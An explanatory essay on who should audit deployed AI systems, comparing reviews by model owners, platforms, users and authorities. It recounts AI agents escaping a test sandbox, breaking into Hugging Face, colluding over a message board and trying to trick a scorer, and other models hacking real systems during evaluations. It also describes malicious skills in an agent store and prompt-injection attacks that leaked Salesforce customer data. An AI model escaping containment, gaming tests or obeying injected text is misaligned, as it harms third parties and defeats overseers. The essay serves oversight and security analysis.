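# Who should audit the security of deployed AI systems: owners, platforms, users and public authorities

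## What is a security review of an AI system, and who can take part in one?

A security review of an AI system examines how well the system resists people who want to steal from it, take control of it or use it for harm, and whether it stays within the powers its operator gave it. The system includes the model, which is a trained network whose weights are the numbers it learned in training, along with the software and data around it, the tools it can operate, and safeguards that limit what people can get out of it. A few companies build most of the leading models, but these reach the public through cloud services and businesses that put them into their own products. Many parties therefore have reason to check such a system, but each has only part of what a thorough check would need.

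Governments have recently taken an interest in who reviews AI systems. On 29 September 2026, six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety practices at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early December the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors before the end of the month.

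Suppose a bank gives its customers an assistant that can read their messages and make payments for them. The bank rents the underlying model from an AI company that does not release its weights, which makes it a closed model. The model runs on a cloud company's servers.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use these words loosely, but the differences between them matter when a company announces that outsiders have looked at its product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, gives workable definitions.

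An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, a tester might send the bank's assistant a thousand hostile messages and count how many end in a payment, which gives a number but no verdict. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If the AI company has told the bank that its staff cannot read customers' conversations, someone who goes through the access records to check this is verifying the claim. Assessment is the general word for either activity or both, whether careful or casual.

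An audit is stricter. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets a standard, or both. The thousand hostile messages could supply evidence for an audit but are not themselves an audit, because nobody has yet said what count would be acceptable. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes an audit as comparing a product's behaviour with expectations that someone has spelled out. Brundage and colleagues' definition also requires an outside party with deep access to non-public information, and by that definition, audits of frontier AI companies did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

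Some of the confusion comes from the history of the word "audit", which Mökander (2023) traces in *Auditing of AI*. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when a British statute required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Social scientists later used the word for field experiments in which researchers send employers matched, fictitious job applications and compare the replies. Many published "audits" of AI follow this experimental model, with outsiders probing a system's outputs, often hoping to expose something. Professional audits grew out of financial auditing, and Mökander reports one sceptical view that they mainly provide comfort.

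### What "security" covers

A security review covers four kinds of failure. One is theft of a customer's data or the model's weights. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

Hijacking is less familiar and mainly threatens AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating tools. NIST, the American standards agency, describes an attacker who plants malicious instructions in data an agent may take in, to make the agent act in harmful ways its user never intended. The bank's assistant could be attacked this way because some of the messages it reads come from strangers.

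Another kind is misuse through failed safeguards, where the user is the attacker and gets help that the system should have refused, such as help with a fraud. The last kind is unauthorised action, where the assistant does something nobody approved, such as making a payment, possibly without any attacker being involved.

Strict definitions of security would exclude that last case. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "security" for resilience against intentional attacks, so a payment that the assistant makes through its own error would be a safety failure. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity with some risks of its own, such as poisoned training data. Brundage and colleagues treat misuse, unintended behaviour and information security as separate categories, but they want auditors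 to cover all three.

The wider sense is useful in practice because when money leaves an account without authority, the bank does not know at first whether an attacker was behind it, and the same control (a limit on what the assistant may pay without a person's approval) helps either way. However, a review in this sense needs more than one method. Security specialists usually begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how. A reviewer who does only this will miss mistakes the assistant makes when no one is attacking it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that threat modelling is in general unsuited to measuring the hazards and harms of AI systems.

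Audits for bias or accuracy differ from security reviews. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the result. Groves (2024) explains the calculation in *Code & conduct*, a study of the law for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The auditor works out the rate at which the tool selects each demographic group and divides the lowest rate by the highest. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the conventional American threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8.

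Such a ratio, like an accuracy score, is an average over ordinary cases, and attackers do not send ordinary cases. An assistant that handles 999 of 1,000 messages correctly may still be unsafe to connect to bank accounts, because an attacker will look for the one message it mishandles and send it repeatedly. Security reviewers therefore rely heavily on red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Red teaming can prove that a flaw exists, but even a hundred failed attacks are only weak evidence that a system is secure.

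### Who does the reviewing

Six kinds of party recur in the debate. The **owner** builds the model and controls its weights. A **platform operator** hosts, distributes or connects systems that others built, as the cloud company does here. A **user** is any person or organisation that uses the system, including the bank (a business customer), the bank's own customers, and most of the outside researchers who look for flaws. A **technical authority** is a government body with the expertise to test AI systems, whether or not it can compel anyone. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the best-known examples. A **regulator** has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose fines. A **hired auditor** examines a company under contract. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as ETSI recognises in its list of stakeholders. For example,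 a company that trained a model, hosted it in its own cloud and sold the finished assistant would be owner, platform operator and supplier at once.

Reviews also differ by the reviewer's relation to the product. In a first-party review, a company checks its own product, as when the AI company attacks its own model in the laboratory. A second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, according to *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of international standards terms. The bank does this kind of review when it tries out the model before signing the contract. A third-party review comes from a body independent of both the supplier and the users, such as a government institute that tests the model (Electropedia, *third-party conformity assessment activity*, 2013).

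Sources disagree about whether a firm that a company hires to examine it is a second-party or a third-party auditor. Raji and colleagues cite the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged an outside non-profit in 2018, as an example of third-party auditing. Groves cites a seemingly similar arrangement, the civil rights audit that the same company, now Meta, commissioned of its platform in 2020, as an example of *second-party* auditing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes any auditor with a contractual tie to the developer as second-party, however scrupulous. Brundage and colleagues accept paid auditors as third parties if they meet conditions such as holding no financial stake in the company and not depending on a single client for much of their income.

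The wording matters when a review is announced as an "independent third-party audit," because readers cannot tell from that phrase alone who chose the auditor, who paid, or who could withhold the findings. Calling such a firm a hired auditor, and asking those questions separately, avoids most of the confusion.

### What each party can see, test and change

Testers classify their access to a model by how much of its inner workings they can see. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the weights and other internal workings. Grey-box access is between the two, and might include the model's intermediate reasoning or the probabilities behind its answers. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, and argue that higher levels of assurance will require more access.

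Reviewers need access to more than the model, because much of what could go wrong with the bank's assistant lies outside it. The table describes one plausible arrangement, but real contracts vary.

| Party | Can see | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (the AI company) | Weights, training records, its own safeguards; not the bank's payment rules | The model, at any depth | The model and its safeguards |
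| Platform operator (the cloud company) | Accounts, traffic and server logs | Its own servers and access controls | Hosting and access; it can cut off the service |
| Business customer (the bank) | Its instructions to the model, customers' conversations, payment records | The whole assistant, with the model as a black box | Instructions, tools and payment limits |
| The bank's customers and outside researchers | Their own conversations | What the chat window and the terms of use allow | Nothing, though they can report a flaw |
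| Technical authority | What the owner agrees to share | The model, sometimes before release | Nothing directly; it advises |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | What its powers and staff stretch to | It can order others to make changes |
| Hired auditor | What the contract opens to it | What the contract covers | Nothing; it reports a conclusion |

The owner can retrain the model but does not know how large a payment the bank lets the assistant make, while the bank knows the limit but cannot look inside the model. Neither can make up for the other by working harder at its own part, because a system can be unsafe even when each part is sound. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but contributes to harm once a developer has built it into an agent that chains many tool calls together.

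### Why a review goes out of date

Suppose a hired auditor examines the assistant in March and finds it sound. In April the AI company replaces the model. In May the bank lets the assistant open invoices that customers forward to it, which gives attackers a new way to send it hostile input. In June the bank offers the assistant to businesses, whose payments are far larger, so any flaw can cause larger losses. The auditor's report is still accurate for the assistant as it was in March, but it covers none of these changes.

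Brundage and colleagues call part of this problem configuration drift. Even if the weights stay the same, someone can change a filter's threshold, the model's standing instructions, its list of tools or the rules that route requests between models, and any of these changes can alter what an attacker can do. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

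The best measurements of the effect come from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini 2026), a study of bias in which language models played a venture capital investor and decided how much to put into start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the suppliers had retired two of them, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but the premium it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. A repeat of the second test five weeks later gave almost the same result, so the change over the year is less likely to be due to chance. The cause remains unknown, partly because the 2025 records do not show which model actually answered.

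None of this measures how quickly a security finding goes out of date, but Facchini's reading of the suppliers' documents bears more directly on security. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter, which is the kind of component a security reviewer tests. In October Google began sending requests for one version of its Gemini model to a newer version. It announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses didn't indicate the change. Stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, the supplier gave less notice than its policy stated. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

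However, Facchini found that every model favoured the elite founders, including the replacements, although the size of the bias changed. Weaknesses to hijacking may well behave similarly, given that NIST finds them in many current agents. If so, the bank should not assume that an old flaw has gone just because the model has a new name, though it should put less trust in an old result that found no flaw.

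Repeating the whole review after every small change would be wasteful. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration the testers used, a review-by date and a list of the components the evidence depends on. When a component changes, the register shows whether to only note the change, have a person confirm that the evidence still holds, or test again. For the bank, a reworded greeting would probably need only a note, and a new payment tool would need a retest. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of reviews to the pace of change, with a deep look at governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

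Both schemes depend on somebody noticing the change and judging it large enough to matter. Financial auditors have conventions about which errors are material, but Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement yet on what should trigger a new certification for an AI system. The bank could avoid some of this difficulty by running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) on its own machines, because it would then decide when the model changed. But it would also have to do much of the checking that the AI company and the cloud company now do.

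## What do owners learn from reviewing their own systems, and what do they miss?

The AI company behind the bank's assistant tests its model long before the bank sees it. Some tests measure what the model could do in the worst case, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Testers run these with the product's filters switched off to measure what the model itself can do. Internal red teamers also attack the version that customers will get, and other staff look for bad behavior, such as cheating on tasks the model cannot solve. The company then decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards, and it publishes the test results in a document called a system card.

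A recent example is the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The two are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to approved organisations, with looser safeguards. Anthropic tested for dangerous knowledge of biology, hacking skill, resistance to misuse and resistance to hijacking. It also tested how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, including whether it escapes from test environments or publishes harmful software in public registries. Two outside bodies, the UK's AISI and the evaluation organisation METR, contributed their own tests.

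The biology results show how much judgement goes into such a card. Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next danger threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision about another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. In both cases Anthropic set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided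 what the results meant.

Owners also monitor their models in use, including inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring of internal use and a review that each model must pass before staff can use it. It also lists ways Anthropic's assessment could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI used these monitors mainly on coding agents that its staff used, and less on models in training or under test.

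### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. In its later technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6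 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part with its usual safeguards reduced.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test run need not stop |
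| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Responders shut it down and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders stopped ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The agents had stored Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

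Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. OpenAI linked it to its own agents nine days after they first got in, partly by luck, because the 19 July alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, about a case it already understood. An alarm also went off on 27 June, and the people who investigated it let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the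 improved monitoring.

### What Anthropic and Meta found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

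The tests ran in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

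Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it should have. Anthropic promised more monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its suppliers. The November system card's test for publishing harmful software probably also comes from this incident.

Meta disclosed much less. On 5 August it said that an error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it had also changed the company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that the error was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped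 from a sandbox (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

Huo (2026), a radio reporter, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The statement omitted who had noticed the break-in and how long that took. Two days later, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask Meta for a timeline, the date it told the victim, and the changes it would make. Anthropic had volunteered most of this information the week before.

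### What the owner's position allows

These cases are a fairly strong argument for review by owners. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a break-in. An outsider who received a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic could search all the transcripts, and did so in two days.

Access to training records also let OpenAI look for causes. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind its research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. The agents were apparently looking for a way around problems they could not solve. An outsider who could only send the model questions would have been very unlikely to work this out,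 and no outsider could have halted the training or locked away the weights.

A common objection to self-review is that the people who build a system share assumptions about it, so they test for the failures they already have in mind. Anthropic assumed that its test environments were sealed, and acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI had aimed its monitoring mainly at other uses of its models.

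Owners reply that they bring in outsiders for exactly this reason. Anthropic says that partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone. That is reasonable, but in this case the partner was part of the problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes another incident at Irregular, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test. Three competing owners had hired the same tester and had the same kind of accident. (AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access, reported incidents in its own tests as well.)

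The other objection is conflict of interest, since a company that finds a serious flaw may have to delay a product or embarrass itself. Blumenthal (2026), another senator, accuses OpenAI of putting performance and profit first when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although OpenAI had disclosed that the model was "less monitorable". OpenAI points to its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses safeguards, and to a board committee that oversees safety, but both are part of OpenAI.

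The better evidence in the owners' favor is that Anthropic reported break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, when it could probably have kept quiet. However, it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had gone public. None of this suggests that either company lied, but a conflict of interest can also affect how hard a company looks for bad news, and that is much more difficult for outsiders to see.

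### Calls for an outside investigation

On 30 July a group of advocates and researchers asked President Trump to investigate the Hugging Face breach "with the support of independent auditors". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), and its president signed it along with people from organisations including Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the AI safety group FAR.AI. The signatories credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently, and wanted investigators to establish how the breach happened, whether the safeguards and reporting had been adequate, and how to prevent another. The next day a larger coalition made a similar appeal to Congress in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

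OpenAI had meanwhile arranged its own outside review. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the improvised message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

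OpenAI also chose the period under review, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says the agents had been leaving each other messages since May, so the investigators could not examine most of the warnings in the table above. Other researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In his letter, Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood had received any data about these posts. The investigators' findings may be sound for the week they studied, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to say how typical that week was.

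METR itself wants future investigations to go further, with investigators running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, according to The Decoder. Representative Casar called OpenAI's answers of 31 August insufficient because the company had not released its logs. By September a Republican-led Senate subcommittee was also investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

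### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A competitor can also review a system, and has expertise that most outsiders lack. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved, and both published their findings that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to protect themselves or undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved at least as well overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following their standing instructions over conflicting user requests, but o3 and o4-mini were generally better at resisting attempts to talk them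 out of their safeguards. In a test for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

Some of these results were unflattering to the company that published them, which counts in the exercise's favour. Still, a competitor is only partly independent. It gains if its rival looks unsafe, but it has reason to be lenient when the rival is testing its models in return. Either company could have withdrawn the other's access. They also build similar products by similar methods, so they may well overlook the same problems.

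The exercise was also narrow. Each company tested models that the other had already released, but the incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing. A model unavailable to customers carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. The companies called the exercise a pilot, but they do not appear to have published a second round.

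## What do the platforms that host and distribute AI systems check?

A platform often stands between the company that builds a model and the people who use it. A cloud catalogue, such as Amazon Bedrock, lets business customers choose models to rent and run on the cloud company's servers. A public model hub, such as Hugging Face, lets people upload models for others to download. A store for agent extensions distributes add-ons for AI agents, such as a connector that lets an agent read a calendar.

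A cloud company decides which models go into its catalogue. Hubs and extension stores usually let almost anyone with an account publish, so they depend much more on automatic scanning and user complaints.

### Cloud catalogues and model hubs

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under an arrangement called shared responsibility. The cloud company protects the servers, the network and the boundary between customers, and each customer secures whatever it builds on top. In the bank's case, the cloud company should make sure that no other customer can read the bank's data. The bank decides what its assistant may read and how much it may pay, but neither the bank nor the cloud company is well placed to check the model itself.

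The bank should therefore not treat a catalogue listing as proof that its own use of the model is secure. The cloud company thought the model worth hosting, but it probably does not know that the bank plans to connect it to payments. The cloud company can repair a reported flaw in the servers. If the flaw is in a closed model, the cloud company can restrict the model or stop offering it, but only the owner can retrain it.

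Model hubs also host some files that can carry code that runs when someone loads them. A hub can scan for malicious code much as an email service scans attachments. According to OpenClaw, an AI assistant project with its own store, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal protects Hugging Face by looking up hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, and comparing them with those of files it already knows. This is fast, but changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so a lookup recognises only exact copies of files that someone has analysed before.

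Hashes also help people who download models. ETSI's standard for AI security requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they release, so anyone with a copy can check that nobody has altered it. This guards against tampering on the hub, a real risk given that intruders got into Hugging Face's servers in July, but it doesn't help if the original publisher was dishonest.

Malware scanning also reveals very little about what a model has learned. Someone could train a model to give harmful advice on one subject and upload it, and the weights would contain no malicious code for a scanner to find. Anyone who downloads the model has to test its behaviour or rely on someone else's tests.

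### How the UK code and the ETSI standard divide the duties

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is an attempt to set out who should do which part of this work. Its 13 voluntary principles run from design to the disposal of old models. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, builds on the code and repeats most of its wording. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

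Both documents assign duties by role. The table applies the four main roles to the bank's assistant.

| Role | Who has it here | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: creates or adapts a model or system | The AI company, and the bank for the assistant it built | Test models and systems that it releases; supply security patches where possible |
| System operator: puts a system to use in its own infrastructure, or does so for others under contract | The bank, and probably the cloud company | Test the system before use; grant it only the permissions it needs; keep logs |
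| Data custodian: controls the data and who may use it | The bank | Make sure the system's use suits the sensitivity of its data |
| End-user: uses the system | The bank's staff and customers | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access |

End-users have few duties. The UK government created the category mainly because the other three groups are responsible for informing and protecting them. A fifth group, affected entities, covers people and other systems that an AI system may affect even though they don't use it.

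One of the more useful duties requires a developer that finds a threat it cannot yet resolve to tell the system operators, who have to tell the end-users. For example, if the AI company knows that hostile text in a message can still sometimes hijack its model, it would have to tell the bank. The bank could then lower the assistant's payment limit and would have to warn its customers.

The documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. System operators *shall* test a system before deploying it and *shall* re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Developers *should* share their own test results with operators, but they don't have to. A customer such as the bank could therefore repeat the AI company's tests without having seen the results. This is probably manageable for a large bank but not for a small shop that adds an assistant to its website.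 Using independent security testers is also only a recommendation.

Neither document gives platforms a role of their own. Under the UK code's guidance, organisations that offer or sell models and components but neither develop nor deploy them are unlikely to be in scope, though other British codes may cover them. Model hubs that only distribute files and extension stores seem to fit that description. But a cloud company that runs the model for the bank deploys it under contract, so it looks like a system operator. ETSI left the exclusion out of its own table of roles and extended the definition of an operator to cover ongoing maintenance, but added no duties specifically for distributors. For cloud services, both documents recommend that developers and operators write contracts that support the other requirements, so it is again up to the customer to ask.

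Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK government would soon update its code to match ETSI's standard. Within weeks, the question of what distributors check became more pressing.

### The malicious skills in OpenClaw's store

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines and extend with "skills" from a store called ClawHub. A skill can use the tools and data the assistant can reach, so a malicious one could steal files or send messages in the user's name.

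Around the start of February 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the company Koi Security, and an OpenClaw assistant named Alex checked all 2,857 skills then in the store. SC Media reports that they found 341 malicious skills (about 12%). Of these, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. At a rate of 12%, a person who installed six skills at random would have had slightly more than a 50% chance of getting at least one malicious one. People do not choose skills at random, so the real risk to a typical user could have been lower or higher.

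Other companies reported similar findings. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the store's first weeks were malicious. It also cites Trend Micro's separate confirmation that skills were spreading Atomic Stealer. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a larger count of 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. VPN Central is a less reliable outlet, so I would not put much weight on the exact number. But if the report is right, only 12 accounts had published all of the packages, and one of them had published 677. ClawHub let anyone publish if their account on GitHub, a site for programmers, was more than a week old. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish might have prevented most of the damage without any inspection of the skills.

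OpenClaw responded on 7 February by announcing that VirusTotal would scan every skill published to its ClawHub store, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. VirusTotal first looks up the hash of the whole package. If it has no earlier analysis, it runs a new scan in which a language model reads the code and describes what it does, such as downloading other programs or accessing sensitive data. ClawHub then approves skills that look harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

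These checks are well suited to the February campaign, since nearly all of the skills Yomtov found installed a known type of malware. They are weaker against a skill that does harm through ordinary written instructions to the assistant, as OpenClaw admitted in its announcement. The store has since added its own checks, including one for skills that appear to do something other than what they declare. However, according to an audit page on ClawHub, its scanner does not run the skill, so it can only examine the files. Repeating Yomtov's count on the current store would be a good way to test how well all these checks work.

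Users still need to make their own checks. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a guide to the store's labels, warns that a pass is no guarantee. It advises people to look at a skill's permissions, the passwords or keys it needs, its source and its owner before installing it, and to install only what they understand and trust. This is sensible advice for programmers, but many people install a skill because they couldn't write it themselves, and they may struggle to judge whether it is safe.

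ClawHub handles complaints differently depending on the problem. If a listing looks malicious or misleading, any signed-in user can report it, and ClawHub may hide it until someone has reviewed it. If a skill's code contains an honest mistake, ClawHub sends the person who found it to the publisher, because it does not maintain or patch other people's code. People report flaws in the store's own website or scanner to ClawHub itself, which by default does not disclose them publicly, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. For users, the honest mistakes worry me most, because a skill with a serious flaw might stay in the store until its publisher fixes it.

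### The flaws in Salesforce Agentforce

Strangers had published the harmful software in that store, but with Agentforce the flaws were in the platform's own product. Agentforce is a service from the software company Salesforce that businesses use to run AI agents on their customer records. On 24 September 2026, the security research team Zenity Labs published a set of Agentforce flaws that it called SalesBleed.

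The researchers had shown that an outsider with no access to a company's Salesforce account could get an agent to send out the company's customer data. The flaws were "zero-click", meaning no employee had to click on anything harmful. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that the agent treated text submitted by strangers as instructions. The demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, but an attacker could have asked for anything else the agent had permission to read. Agents could also post fraudulent messages on a company's internal Slack chat.

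Zenity reported the flaws privately on 1 June. According to Poireault, Salesforce fully fixed the data leak eleven weeks later, on 18 August. The Slack problem took longer, according to the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). By 20 August Slack messages showed who was behind them, and by 21 September an agent needed a user's confirmation before it could post. Zenity published three days later. Public documents contain no evidence that anyone used the flaws in a real attack.

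Salesforce had already patched a similar flaw in September 2025. Noma Security had found that this flaw, ForcedLeak, could expose customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that part of the fix was to enforce Trusted URLs, a control that restricts which web addresses an agent can use. Capsule Security also found flaws in Salesforce's and Microsoft's agent platforms that could have leaked data. Both companies had patched them by the time the reports came out in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). SalesBleed later bypassed Trusted URLs.

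Trusted URLs limits where data can go after an attacker has hijacked an agent, but it does not prevent the hijacking. It is still worth having, since nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following hostile text. Because agents can still be hijacked, more flaws of this kind are likely, at Salesforce and elsewhere. Zenity's researchers think the same risk exists wherever an agent reads text from outsiders, can display links or images, and has access to sensitive data.

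Customers can reduce that risk themselves. In Zenity's test, the agent could read existing customers' account records as well as the new sales enquiries it was handling. A business that needed help only with enquiries could have withheld the account records. The duty to grant only necessary permissions is meant to prevent such unneeded access. Salesforce could repair the control for all its customers, but each customer knew best which records its agent needed.

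### How good a reviewer is a platform?

The strongest argument for having platforms check security is their reach. ClawHub can block a skill for everyone who might download it, and can look for patterns across publishers that no single user would notice. A hosted service such as Agentforce can fix a shared control centrally. The bank has no such power over other people's systems, and an AI company may not know which extensions people have connected to its model.

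However, outside security companies found all the flaws and malicious skills described above. This is weaker evidence against the platforms than it looks, because a flaw that Salesforce finds and repairs quietly does not make the news. The ClawHub case is harder to excuse, because one researcher with an AI assistant checked the entire store, and the store's operators could presumably have done the same.

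Money may partly explain why platforms don't check more strictly. A cloud company earns more when customers use the models in its catalogue, and strict checks can delay a listing or put buyers off. But ClawHub, an open-source marketplace, had the worst problem, and its openness to new publishers seems a better explanation there than a wish to protect sales.

Customers also have trouble judging how well a platform checks its own service. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026), updated on 3 November 2026, lists which tests took place in the latest security testing of Agentforce and their scope, but leaves out the findings. It refers customers to a separate third-party report for an assessment of how Salesforce handles the flaws it finds. Salesforce has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that are still open, since attackers could use them. But it could publish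 how many serious flaws its testers found and how long the repairs took, and customers would learn much more from those figures than from knowing that a test took place.

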